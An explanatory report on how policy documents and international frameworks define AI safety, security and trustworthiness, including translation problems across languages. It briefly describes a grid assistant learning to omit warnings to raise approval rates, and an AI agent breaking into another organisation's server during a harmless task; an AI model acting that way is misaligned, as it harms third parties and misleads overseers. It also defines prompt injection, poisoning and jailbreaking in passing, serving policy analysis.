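# AI security and its place in international work on AI safety and trustworthiness

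## What AI security, safety, reliability and trustworthiness mean

AI security is the protection of an artificial intelligence system, its data and its model from deliberate attack or theft. Governments also want AI systems to work consistently, cope with unusual conditions, avoid hurting people, keep personal information private and treat people fairly. Policy documents usually call a system with all these properties, including security, "trustworthy". Governments also pursue "AI safety", a term that includes security in some documents but not in others. The people who work on these aims come from different professions and negotiate in different international bodies, though they often deal with the same AI systems.

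### An assistant for the electricity network

Before a high-voltage line is switched off for repair, someone has to check that the neighbouring lines can carry its load. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, has started to hand part of this checking to an assistant built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) describes a tool that compares new maintenance requests with past ones, flags anomalies and recommends next steps, while human operators make the final decision. The tool began as a pilot. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026), written for the company that built the tool, reports that it now runs in production and processes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night.

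A similar assistant at another network operator might read repair requests, look up procedures and old records, and advise staff which lines they can switch off and when. Staff would usually take its advice. Many things can go wrong with such a system, and much of the vocabulary of AI policy consists of names for them.

The simplest failures involve no malicious intent. For example, the assistant overlooks that a parallel line is already out of service and recommends a repair for the same Tuesday. Reliability is how consistently a system performs as intended under stated conditions, so an assistant that often makes such mistakes is unreliable. Language models also "hallucinate", meaning they present invented information as fact. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the Californian tool's developers had operators test its components one at a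 time for this reason.

A system will eventually face conditions outside the stated ones, such as a heatwave worse than any in the assistant's training records or a broken sensor that feeds it nonsense. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs or surroundings change, whether by chance or by an attacker's design. A broken sensor and a forged reading test the same property, which is one reason safety and security researchers both regard robustness as their subject.

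AI safety is the prevention of harm caused by AI systems. Most bad advice only wastes an analyst's time, but it becomes a safety matter when it could cause a blackout or put a crew to work on a live line. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now revising, takes its definition from an international standard: a safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. A reliable system can still be unsafe. If a written procedure wrongly allows repairs that leave a hospital on a single supply line, an assistant that applies it correctly is reliable but endangers the hospital each time.

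Misalignment, which is harder to spot, means that an AI system pursues goals or uses methods that its developers did not intend. For example, if the developers train the assistant to maximise the number of requests that staff approve per hour, it may learn to leave out warnings that slow approval. Nobody has tampered with it, and it is doing well by the measure its developers chose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying mistake goal misspecification, meaning that the objective is an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wanted.

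People can also cause harm deliberately. An outsider might tamper with the assistant so that it recommends the wrong line, which is a failure of AI security. An employee with a valid login might ask it which lines a city most depends on and sell the answer. This is misuse, which means using a working AI system to do harm. The employee has not broken into anything, and the assistant has answered correctly. Documents differ on whether "AI safety" covers such cases. Bengio and colleagues include harm from malicious misuse as well as from malfunction, while other authors reserve the term for unintended harm.

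The assistant may also leak confidential information. For example, a power company might ask an innocent question and receive an answer containing a competitor's repair schedule, which is valuable because outages move electricity prices. If the answer includes an employee's medical reason for rescheduling a job, it also breaches privacy. Such leaks can happen without an attacker, so an organisation that looks only for intruders will miss them.

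Trustworthiness is the umbrella term for the properties whose absence these cases illustrate, and it usually also covers fairness and transparency. NIST treats reliable performance as the basis for the other properties and warns that improving one property can weaken another. *The terminology of AI regulation* (Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele) describes trust, by contrast, as an attitude that people form from relationships, needs and stakes, and argues that people tend to trust AI systems partly because the systems converse much as humans do. Control-room staff could come to trust the assistant because it writes fluent English, regardless of its error rate. Policy frameworks aim to improve the system's properties, which may or may not lead people to trust it.

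### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security specialists protect three properties of data and systems. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the system without permission, so the system's output still serves its owner's purpose. Availability means that authorised people can use the system when they need it. For the network operator, confidentiality covers the repair schedule and the model, and integrity covers the outage records and the advice. Availability matters most on the night of a storm, when staff have forty requests to reorder and no time to do it by hand.

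Three kinds of attack come up constantly in policy documents:

- Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, so that it follows them.
- Data poisoning is an attack that plants examples in training data to change how the model behaves.
- Model theft is the taking of a model, or of enough detail to rebuild it, without the owner's permission.

Each of these attacks exploits a vulnerability, meaning a weakness in the system that an attacker can use. Only model theft comes close to matching a single one of the three properties, as a loss of confidentiality. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, lists prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, and again under a separate heading for misuse. If the network operator learns only that its assistant has suffered a prompt injection,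 it still has to investigate whether it has lost secrets, received false advice or is about to lose the service.

### Three things that "security" can mean

So far, "security" has meant protecting the AI system. The word has two other common uses in AI policy, and much confusion arises when people switch between meanings without saying so.

Security can mean protecting people from harm done with AI. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent letters to the power company's customers threatens their security in this sense, even though nobody has attacked the chatbot. The term can also refer to national security, the protection of a state from hostile powers, terrorism and serious crime. A foreign government that wants to black out a city is a national security problem whether it tampers with the assistant, uses its own AI system to find weak points, or sends someone with explosives.

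The British government used "security" in the two wider senses when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gives as examples of "serious AI risks with security implications" the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. These are all harmful uses of AI rather than attacks on AI systems.

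Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* nonetheless told its readers, mostly computer security professionals, that the institute would now be dedicated to countering "AI cyber threats". That phrase is narrower than the government's list, and ambiguous, since it could mean threats to AI or threats from it. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) also moved between the senses, but openly and with an argument. AI Now, a research organisation, pointed out that advanced AI models have cyber vulnerabilities of their own, so a state that builds them into its defence systems may weaken its national security. In this argument, protecting the AI system is a means of protecting the state.

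Some work needs more than one of these senses. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what the field should do. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets ranked highest for importance, and it concerns both the protection of AI systems and national security. The agenda also covers how AI changes ordinary cybersecurity and calls for harmonised terminology.

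Problems arise when people assume that funding or authority for one kind of security also provides another. A government can spend heavily on "AI security" by studying whether chatbots help people make weapons, yet leave a network operator's AI assistant as exposed to attack as before. Likewise, a company can prevent spies from copying its model and still sell a subscription to a fraudster.

### Two professions and an older one

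Computer security developed as a defence against adversaries. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) reduce security thinking to three elements: an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to harm or take it, and a vulnerability that the adversary can use. Many specialists consider problems without an adversary to be outside their field. Vassilev and colleagues, for instance, expressly exclude design flaws that make an AI system inaccurate in ordinary use from their catalogue.

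According to Lin and colleagues, AI safety research took shape from the mid-2000s around worries that hypothetical machines with general intelligence might not share human values and that people might be unable to control them. Later work, notably *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Dario Amodei and others in 2016, addressed accidents in existing machine-learning systems, such as harmful side effects of a badly chosen objective. Protection against malicious people was a related but separate field. Some influential documents later broadened "AI safety" to include malicious use.

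Lin and colleagues explain why the two fields need different tools with an example from communications engineering. Suppose a substation sends the network operator a message *m*, the temperature of a line, and electrical noise may corrupt it on the way. So that the receiver can detect errors, the substation attaches a checksum, a short number *S* = CRC(*m*) calculated from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation on the message that arrived, *m′*, and knows there is an error if CRC(*m′*) differs from *S*. This works well against noise but is useless against an intelligent opponent, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To stop the opponent, the substation needs a code that depends on both the message and a secret key *k*, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which nobody without the key can feasibly forge.

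The same gap appears when people test AI systems. If the assistant handles ten thousand ordinary repair requests correctly, its owner has good evidence that it will handle the next one correctly. The owner has much less evidence about how it will handle a request from an attacker who has deliberately searched for the one wording that misleads it.

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two fields by where they start. Safety work starts from the bad consequences of a failure, and security work from particular components or properties that need protecting. After the same blackout, a safety researcher would probably ask first how the advice led to the harm, and a security specialist how somebody compromised the assistant. Both questions need answers. In *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, which reports on a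 meeting of governance specialists, Tewari and Hickok (2026) warn that rules that treat safety and security as one thing can fail to address either well.

Safety engineering in aviation, nuclear power and defence predates AI safety. From that perspective, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises AI developers for blurring "safety" into "alignment" or tests of "capabilities", and insists that the word should refer to protecting human lives, the environment and critical assets. Power engineers, meanwhile, have long used "security" to mean a grid's ability to withstand the sudden loss of a line. NIST's concept note for a guide to AI in critical infrastructure, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), includes among its tasks "harmonizing and bridging definitions" between AI, infrastructure and related fields.

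### The international bodies

Several organisations try to settle such matters across borders, and their roles differ.

- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, issued principles for trustworthy AI in 2019, and the OECD also runs an online catalogue of AI policies.
- The United Nations gives nearly every state a voice, through General Assembly resolutions and, more recently, a scientific panel and a regular intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
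- The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023.
- The AI summits, a series that began in Britain in November 2023, bring governments and companies together to issue declarations and make voluntary promises.
- ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, publish technical standards, which bind a company only when a law or a contract requires them.
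- The national AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain calls its own a security institute, and the United States calls its counterpart, inside NIST, a Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

These bodies overlap in practice. The governments at the first summit initiated the *International AI Safety Report*, and experts nominated by more than 30 countries and by organisations including the OECD and the UN advise its writers. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that the report's secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute. An institute with "security" in its name therefore supports the best-known international document with "safety" in its title. Tewari and Hickok find no comprehensive multilateral treaty on AI safety, and no independent international institution with a mandate to check whether governments and companies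 keep their promises.

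## Where definitions draw the line between safety and security

The boundary between AI safety and AI security can affect who gets a research grant. The US National Science Foundation ran a funding programme for safe learning systems that excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded such work under a separate programme. Qi and colleagues give both examples in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, and worry about boundaries that are left unstated. For example, academics might campaign for "AI safety" regulation, assuming that it includes security. If the officials who draft the rules come from a field that separates the two, they may omit security unintentionally.

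Four recent works separate safety from security in different ways. One does so by intent, one by the direction of harm, one by counting any harm as a safety matter, and one by who decides how much risk is acceptable.

### Intent

Lin and colleagues sort risks by whether somebody meant to cause them. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" to people, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. They separate the two because accidents and attacks call for different tools, just as a checksum can catch random transmission errors but catching deliberate forgery requires a code with a secret key. A funder or regulator who knows which kind of risk is at issue can hire people with the right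 expertise.

This works well for many systems. A medical model can be secure against data theft and still be unsafe because it is biased. Misuse is harder to place because it can fall outside both definitions. If a fraudster asks a chatbot for a persuasive letter and gets one straight away, the harm is intended, so it falls outside the definition of safety. But nobody has attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations, so it seems to fall outside the definition of security too. Lin and colleagues do list deliberate misuse under security, which fits their general principle better than the wording of their definition.

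### The direction of harm

Qi and colleagues define safety as preventing the harm that a system might do to its surroundings, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. Zhao's *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) takes a similar distinction from the assurance researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which safety is about the system harming its environment and security is about the environment harming the system.

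Qi and colleagues argue that risk management has to pursue both safety and security by name, whatever definitions an organisation prefers, because people trained in one tradition tend to overlook the other. As evidence, they searched a technical report on one of Meta's Llama language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them in a discussion of AI security. This evidence is weak, because a team can test for attacks without calling the work "security".

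Their mathematical argument is better. To reduce accidents, developers usually choose the model's parameters *θ* to minimise the average loss, E[*L*(*θ*, *x*)], over the situations *x* they expect to occur. If an attacker can pick any *x* from a set *A*, developers instead need to minimise the worst case, max *L*(*θ*, *x*) over all *x* in *A*. A fault that ordinary use triggers once in a million times barely affects the average, but an attacker who controls the trigger can set it off every time.

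A safeguard can therefore do well on safety and badly on security, or the reverse. Qi and colleagues think critics dismiss chatbot filters too quickly, because filters that a determined attacker can defeat still reduce accidental harm.

### Any harm, whoever causes it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "safety" in the wider sense that includes malicious misuse. Its glossary calls an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whatever the source. Lin and colleagues criticise the 2025 edition for being equally broad.

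The same glossary defines security as resilience to "technical interference" such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. On this view, safety is an outcome and security is one of the properties that help bring it about. The glossary gives poor cybersecurity as an example of a "risk factor" because it makes an AI system easier for malicious people to obtain and misuse.

A wide definition suits a report for governments. A minister who wants to know how likely AI is to contribute to a chemical attack needs an estimate that covers every route, accidental or not. But such an estimate gives the minister little help in deciding whether to hire security specialists or alignment researchers.

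The glossary's definition of "AI safety" is also broader than the report's contents. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias and privacy, which the previous edition covered. A biased medical model is a safety problem under the glossary's definition, although a reader going by the chapter headings would conclude that it is not.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

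In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) bases the definition of safety on ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide to including safety in technical standards. Under the guide, something is safe when it carries no intolerable risk, and risk depends on how likely and how serious a harm would be. Society's current values determine what is tolerable, and designers have to anticipate "reasonably foreseeable misuse". For security, Singhal uses a formal definition from computer science, in which a policy divides a system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and any entry into an unauthorised state is a breach.

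Singhal draws three contrasts from these definitions:

- **Reference.** Engineers measure safety against the risk that society will tolerate, and security against a policy that the system's owner has written.
- **Scope.** Safety belongs to the whole system, including the people who use it. Security applies at the boundaries that a policy draws, often around a single component.
- **End state.** Safety work can stop once the remaining risk is tolerable, at least until conditions change. Security work against an opponent who adapts has no such resting point.

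In Singhal's example, a gun is secure when it is locked in a cabinet that only its owner can open. Safety means that people in a society do not shoot one another, which depends more on laws, liability, training and norms than on the lock.

Singhal then applies the contrasts to frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers set capability thresholds for their own models and promise safeguards for any model that crosses one. The developers concentrate on the model and its immediate perimeter, and they judge for themselves whether the safeguards suffice. Meta, for example, commits to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but it decides what is acceptable. Singhal concludes that the frameworks are closer to security than to safety. They may still reduce risk, for instance by keeping dangerous tools away from a model, but they do not establish that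 the remaining risk is tolerable.

One objection is that developers who set their own limits can still be doing safety work, just as a company that sets the load limit for its own bridge is still doing safety engineering, however questionably. Singhal also accepts that the contrasts are not fixed and that engineers can build security across a whole system. The stronger part of the argument is that a model staying within its developer's limits is not evidence that the public would accept the risk.

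### Five cases

The following five cases show how much the line between safety and security depends on the choice of definition. None of the four works discusses all five cases, so some entries in the table apply a work's definition to a case it does not discuss.

1. A medical model misses a disease more often in one group of patients because its training data contained few of them.
2. A criminal takes over a self-driving vehicle remotely and crashes it.
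3. A user talks a chatbot into giving harmful advice that its safeguards should have stopped.
4. A thief copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can now run the model elsewhere.
5. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks largely by itself, attacks another organisation's computers although no human told it to.

| Case | Lin and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Singhal |
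|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased medical model | Safety | Safety | Safety by definition, but outside the edition's scope | Safety |
| Hijacked vehicle | Security breach that causes a safety failure | Security first, then safety | Both | Both |
| Chatbot talked into harmful advice | Security if the user was malicious, safety if not | Security when the safeguard fails, safety if harm follows | Safety | Security if the advice breaks the developer's policy; also safety if the misuse was foreseeable |
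| Stolen weights | Security | Security, then safety if someone uses the copy to do harm | Security, and a risk factor for safety | Security; also safety if the overall risk becomes intolerable |
| Agent attacks a third party | Safety by cause, though the victim needs security tools | Safety for the agent's developer, security for the victim | Safety, as a malfunction | Safety; also security if the agent broke the developer's policy |

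There is no real disagreement about the biased model, and less than one might expect about the hijacked vehicle. Lin and colleagues call the crash a safety failure, as most people would, even though their definition of safety covers only unintended harm and the hijacker intends the crash.

The definitions start to diverge in the case of the chatbot. Under an intent test, the same wrong medical advice is a safety failure if a patient relies on it, but a security failure if an attacker has worked to get it past the filters. An investigator therefore needs to know what the user wanted, which may not be clear from the conversation log. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area of people who provoke AI systems out of curiosity or for amusement, and mention the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example.

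Qi and colleagues also use their two objectives to explain a dispute about "jailbreaking", which means wording requests so that a chatbot ignores its safeguards. Critics argued that the resulting instructions for making a bomb were too naive to be dangerous, so the problem hardly mattered. Qi and colleagues reply that the safeguard is itself worth protecting, so security has failed if an attacker can break it, even if the chatbot's answer is useless. They expect the potential harm to grow as models become more capable, and want defenders to learn from the failures now.

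The classification could also matter in court. According to Qi and colleagues, an American company that installed no safeguards could be liable for the resulting harm. If the company followed best practice and a user defeated its safeguards, the user's act might break the causal link between the company and the harm. They stress that this area of law is unsettled.

Definitions differ on when the theft of model weights affects safety. In the causal chain that Qi and colleagues describe, safety fails only if harm follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Guide 51 define safety by the likelihood of harm, so a theft that makes serious misuse much more likely has already reduced safety, even if the thief never runs the model.

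### An attack that nobody ordered

In the fifth case, a developer gives an agent a harmless task, and the agent breaks into a stranger's server because a file there would help. The 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that this can happen. Because nobody wanted the break-in, under the intent test it is an accident with a misaligned system, and therefore a safety failure.

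But Lin and colleagues chose intent as their test because accidents and attacks require different defences, and here an attack whose cause points to safety requires a defence from security. The victim faces something that looks for weaknesses and can change its approach when one route fails. A checksum would be useless against it, so the victim needs the secret-key code.

One could keep the test by attributing the intention to the agent itself. But Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminal organisations, state-backed groups and malicious insiders as adversaries, all of them human. Adding a misaligned agent to the list would make alignment, which they place at the centre of AI safety, part of security. Whether an AI system can intend anything is also a philosophical question, and the victim's security staff cannot wait for an answer while an intruder is in their network.

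The direction of harm is a better guide, because it classifies each system separately. The developer's agent harmed its surroundings, which is a safety failure, while the victim's system was harmed by its surroundings, which is a security failure. The definition from Qi and colleagues needs a small change, because it describes security as protection from "malicious" outsiders. The version that Zhao takes from Bloomfield and Rushby does not mention malice, so it needs no change.

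Singhal objects to saying that such an agent has "gone rogue", because the phrase obscures the role of the people involved. Somebody gave the agent a goal, connected it to tools and set the limits it broke. The same behaviour can break one developer's policy and comply with another's. If the developer had never forbidden the agent to probe outside networks, there would be no breach on the developer's side under a policy test, but the victim would have lost just as much.

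### Languages with one word, or the wrong two

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) calls English one of the few languages that distinguish safety from security. Chinese *anquan* and German *Sicherheit* each cover both. German engineers often add a qualifier, as in *funktionale Sicherheit* (functional safety) and *Informationssicherheit* (information security), but "KI-Sicherheit" on its own could mean either AI safety or AI security.

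French has separate words for safety and security, but which is which depends on the industry. In nuclear power, *sûreté* concerns accidents and *sécurité* concerns malicious acts, while in aviation the meanings are reversed. A translator of an AI document has no obvious reason to prefer either industry's usage.

Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, describes the problems Chinese engineers face because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The name of one research approach, "security-informed safety", translates as something like "safety-informed safety". The effect on reviews may be more serious. A manufacturer might claim to have dealt with every hazard it identified in a self-driving car, and someone might object that an attacker could install a forged software update that changes how the car perceives its surroundings. The objection is about security, but it defeats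 the safety claim. If the paperwork calls both matters *anquan* problems, reviewers may recheck the list of hazards and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers.

Zhao proposes that new papers and textbooks use *anbao*, a word for protecting people and premises, when they mean security. Laws and existing standards would keep their official names. Zhao supports the change with reasoning and examples like this one, not with a count of reviews that went wrong.

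The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and the ambiguity carries over into English versions of Chinese documents. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, which later editions have replaced. The title uses "safety", but the first principle is a vision of "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that the double meaning often obscures which kind of extreme risk a Chinese author has in mind.

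The word can also cover political control. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a set of national standards as "safety- and security-related" and finds that they reflect leaders' concern about output the Communist Party considers objectionable. None of the four definitions above was written with that concern in mind.

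### One resolution in six languages

The problem already appears in a text that governments negotiated, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. Not every language version keeps all three English adjectives. The table compares them with the French draft and the final Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German texts, although German is not an official UN language.

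| Language | Wording in the title | Approximate meaning |
|---|---|---|
| English | safe, secure and trustworthy | |
| French | *sûrs, sécurisés et dignes de confiance* | safe, secured and worthy of trust |
| Russian | *bezopasnykh, zashchishchennykh i nadezhnykh* | safe or secure, protected and reliable |
| Chinese | *anquan, kekao he zhide xinlai* | safe or secure, reliable and trustworthy |
| Spanish | *seguros y fiables* | safe or secure, and reliable |
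| German | *sicherer und vertrauenswürdiger* | safe or secure, and trustworthy |

Spanish and German use one adjective for both "safe" and "secure". The Chinese text keeps three adjectives but translates "secure" as *kekao*, "reliable", which is a different property. *Kekao* appears twice in one sentence of the preamble, first in the three-part formula and then in a list of qualities that such systems must have. A later paragraph on safeguards calls for investment in physical security and the security of AI systems, and the Chinese text uses *anquan* again for "security".

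The resolution does not bind governments, so these differences create no legal duties, though in a treaty they could. Qi and colleagues recall that negotiators on nuclear cooperation had to separate safety from security carefully, partly because Chinese and Russian each use one word for both and partly because sharing security methods could expose a country's weaknesses. They fear a similar misunderstanding over AI. The United States might propose an agreement on "AI safety" and intend it to cover security, while partners used to separating the two in other fields might be surprised by how much they were expected to discuss.

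Negotiators can avoid much of this difficulty by describing the harm they want to prevent instead of relying on the word "safety" or "security". An obligation to stop outsiders from copying a model's weights is far easier to translate than an obligation to make the model "secure".

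## How international frameworks fit security into trustworthiness

Most international frameworks list both safety and security among the properties of a trustworthy AI system, which avoids choosing between rival definitions of the two. They can treat security as a separate property, as part of a broader one such as reliability, or as a condition a system must meet before its other properties matter much. This choice affects who checks for security, what evidence they accept, and whether an organisation may give up some security to gain something else.

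### The OECD principle

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to its principles. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, that endorse these principles. *AI Robustness, Security and Safety* (Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco, 2024) uses the Recommendation's Principle 1.4 to compare AI rules around the world.

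Under Principle 1.4, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe so that they "function appropriately" and do not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks", both in normal use and in "foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". The text does not define the three properties or distinguish between them, so a chatbot that leaks customer records and a robot arm that hits a worker both fall short of the same requirement. The word "unreasonable" also leaves open who decides how much risk is acceptable, a question Singhal considers central to safety.

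Ministers revised the OECD AI Principles in May 2024. Principle 1.4 now calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". These mechanisms are useful whether the system is misaligned or an intruder has taken it over, and staff can use them before they know which. The revision also added information integrity to the principle, which now touches on false content as well as break-ins.

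Only Principle 1.4 has "security" in its title, but other principles also contain relevant text. Principle 1.2, on human rights, fairness and privacy, calls for safeguards against intentional and unintentional misuse. The revision moved risk management to Principle 1.5, on accountability, although the summary in OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* still includes continual risk assessment. Unlike 1.4, Principle 1.5 also identifies who is responsible. "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active role in a system's life cycle, should manage risks according to "their roles, the context, and their ability to act". Both the network operator and the company that built its assistant are AI actors, but the text does not divide the work between them. The OECD stresses that readers should consider the principles "as a whole".

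### The NIST list

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The system should be "valid and reliable", safe, "secure and resilient", and "accountable and transparent". It should also protect privacy, keep harmful bias under control, and produce outputs that people can understand.

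NIST lists security separately from safety, but together with resilience. A secure system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability, while a resilient one withstands unexpected events or at least degrades "safely and gracefully". NIST extends resilience to cover "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse)" of a model or its data.

NIST places robustness under "valid and reliable", whereas the OECD groups it with security. In NIST's diagram, "valid and reliable" forms the base, as a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and "accountable and transparent" runs alongside all the others. Security is one of the other five entries, which have no special position.

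### The other frameworks

ISO/IEC 22989, a standard for AI vocabulary, is a source of concepts for NIST's framework, according to arc42's *NIST AI RMF*. But the NIST chapter on trustworthiness takes most of its formal definitions from another ISO/IEC document, TS 5723. ISO/IEC 22989 defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and lists security as one example among many characteristics. A companion technical report, TR 24028, surveys threats such as data poisoning and model theft, as well as possible countermeasures, but sets no requirements.

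UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. One of the Recommendation's ten principles covers both safety and security, but it defines safety risks as unwanted harms and security risks as vulnerabilities to attack.

The G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI came out of the Hiroshima AI Process. *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga et al., 2025) describes the process's policy package as the first international framework to combine guiding principles with a code of conduct. The code lists actions for developers. One covers physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, and another is to look for vulnerabilities and patterns of misuse after release.

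The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty binds states that ratify it once it is in force. Security appears in the article on reliability, as something a state's requirements could include. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security.

Version 2.0 of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, sorts risks into those from the technology itself, those from its use, and those from its wider effects on society. The Chinese text calls all three *anquan* risks, a word that covers both safety and security, so it has no separate category for security. It lists attacks on models alongside unreliable output among the risks of the technology.

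| Framework | Where security sits | Is misuse included? | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Principle 1.4 | A named property, grouped with robustness and safety | Yes, if foreseeable; Principle 1.2 adds more | AI actors, according to their roles (Principle 1.5) |
| NIST framework | A separate property, paired with resilience | Yes, through resilience | Organisations that choose to use it |
| ISO/IEC 22989 and TR 24028 | A separate property, one of many examples | Not in the definition of trustworthiness | Nobody; they supply terms and background |
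| UNESCO Recommendation | A separate kind of risk within a joint principle | Partly; it rules out uses such as mass surveillance | Mainly governments, also AI actors |
| G7 code of conduct | A separate action | Yes, including after release | Developers of the most advanced systems |
| Council of Europe convention | Part of reliability | In the preamble, with repressive uses as the main concern | States that ratify it |
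| China's framework 2.0 | Part of a single category, *anquan* | Yes, among the risks of use | Developers, operators and users |

None of these frameworks makes security a condition for all the other properties, though there is a good argument for doing so. If somebody alters the model after the network operator has tested its assistant for reliability, safety and fairness, the test results no longer describe the assistant in use. NIST uses similar reasoning about transparency, noting that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system has the other properties. NIST's *AI Research* makes a weaker claim about security, that trustworthiness "depends in part on how secure" AI technologies are.

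The argument does not prove that security matters most. An assistant that nobody can tamper with is still useless if its advice is wrong, which is a reason to put reliability at the base. Both are necessary, and a diagram that puts only one of them at the base may lead readers to underrate the other.

### What the placement changes

NIST's framework leaves assessment to the organisation, which works through four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Because the framework lists security separately and refers to NIST's existing cybersecurity guidelines, a company can give that part to its security team. The team would already know the structure of NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which, according to the National Law Review, arranges AI-specific risks under NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

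NIST lists adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to mislead a model, as a security concern, but puts robustness under reliability. The security team and the engineers who test reliability could each reasonably expect the other to test for misleading inputs, and so leave them untested. The OECD makes this less likely by covering the whole problem under one principle, but it does not specify which team should do the testing.

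NIST notes that a system's designer and the organisation that deploys it may also see the characteristics differently. NIST is planning a guide for critical infrastructure, which will cover energy, water and transport, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). It wants the guide to help operators tell developers and others in their supply chains what they require. The network operator could then specify which attacks its assistant has to withstand, instead of asking the builder for a "trustworthy" product.

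Where a framework places security also affects the evidence companies provide. If a government treats security as part of reliability, as the Council of Europe's convention allows, a company may offer the ordinary performance tests it already has, which reveal little about its system's resistance to attack. Under the G7 code, a developer has to address access controls and insider threats separately, and performance results can't substitute for that. Cortés and colleagues list five ways in which institutes and developers check large language models: studying their internal processes, auditing data and training, measuring performance, diagnosing failures, and testing resistance to attack. Only the last is chiefly a security test, and a model could do very well on the other four even if an outsider could easily manipulate it.

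Cortés and colleagues also complain that technologists, regulators and policymakers use terms such as "safety" and "alignment" inconsistently, which makes it harder to align policies. Even efforts to standardize the vocabulary add to the inconsistency. Vassilev and colleagues intend their catalogue of attacks to provide a common language, but the abstract of the draft they released for comment in November 2026 refers to "SI systems", apparently short for "super intelligence". Another recent NIST draft uses that term.

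That other draft, a guide to managing technology risks across an organisation, gives security much more prominence than the AI framework does. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the draft's position is that "cybersecurity governance should be central to all risk management activities". Organisations would express every technology risk in terms of money, mission and reputation, so that executives can divide resources among "competing risk types". The same security weakness could therefore be one of seven concerns in an AI review but the central concern in a company-wide review. The two documents are compatible, since the AI framework describes a system's properties and the draft describes an organisation's management, but a company that uses both will have to decide which review prevails when their conclusions conflict.

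### How NIST treats trade-offs

The trade-offs NIST describes include those between interpretability and privacy, and between accuracy and interpretability. When data are scarce, techniques that protect privacy can also make a system less accurate, which may affect fairness.

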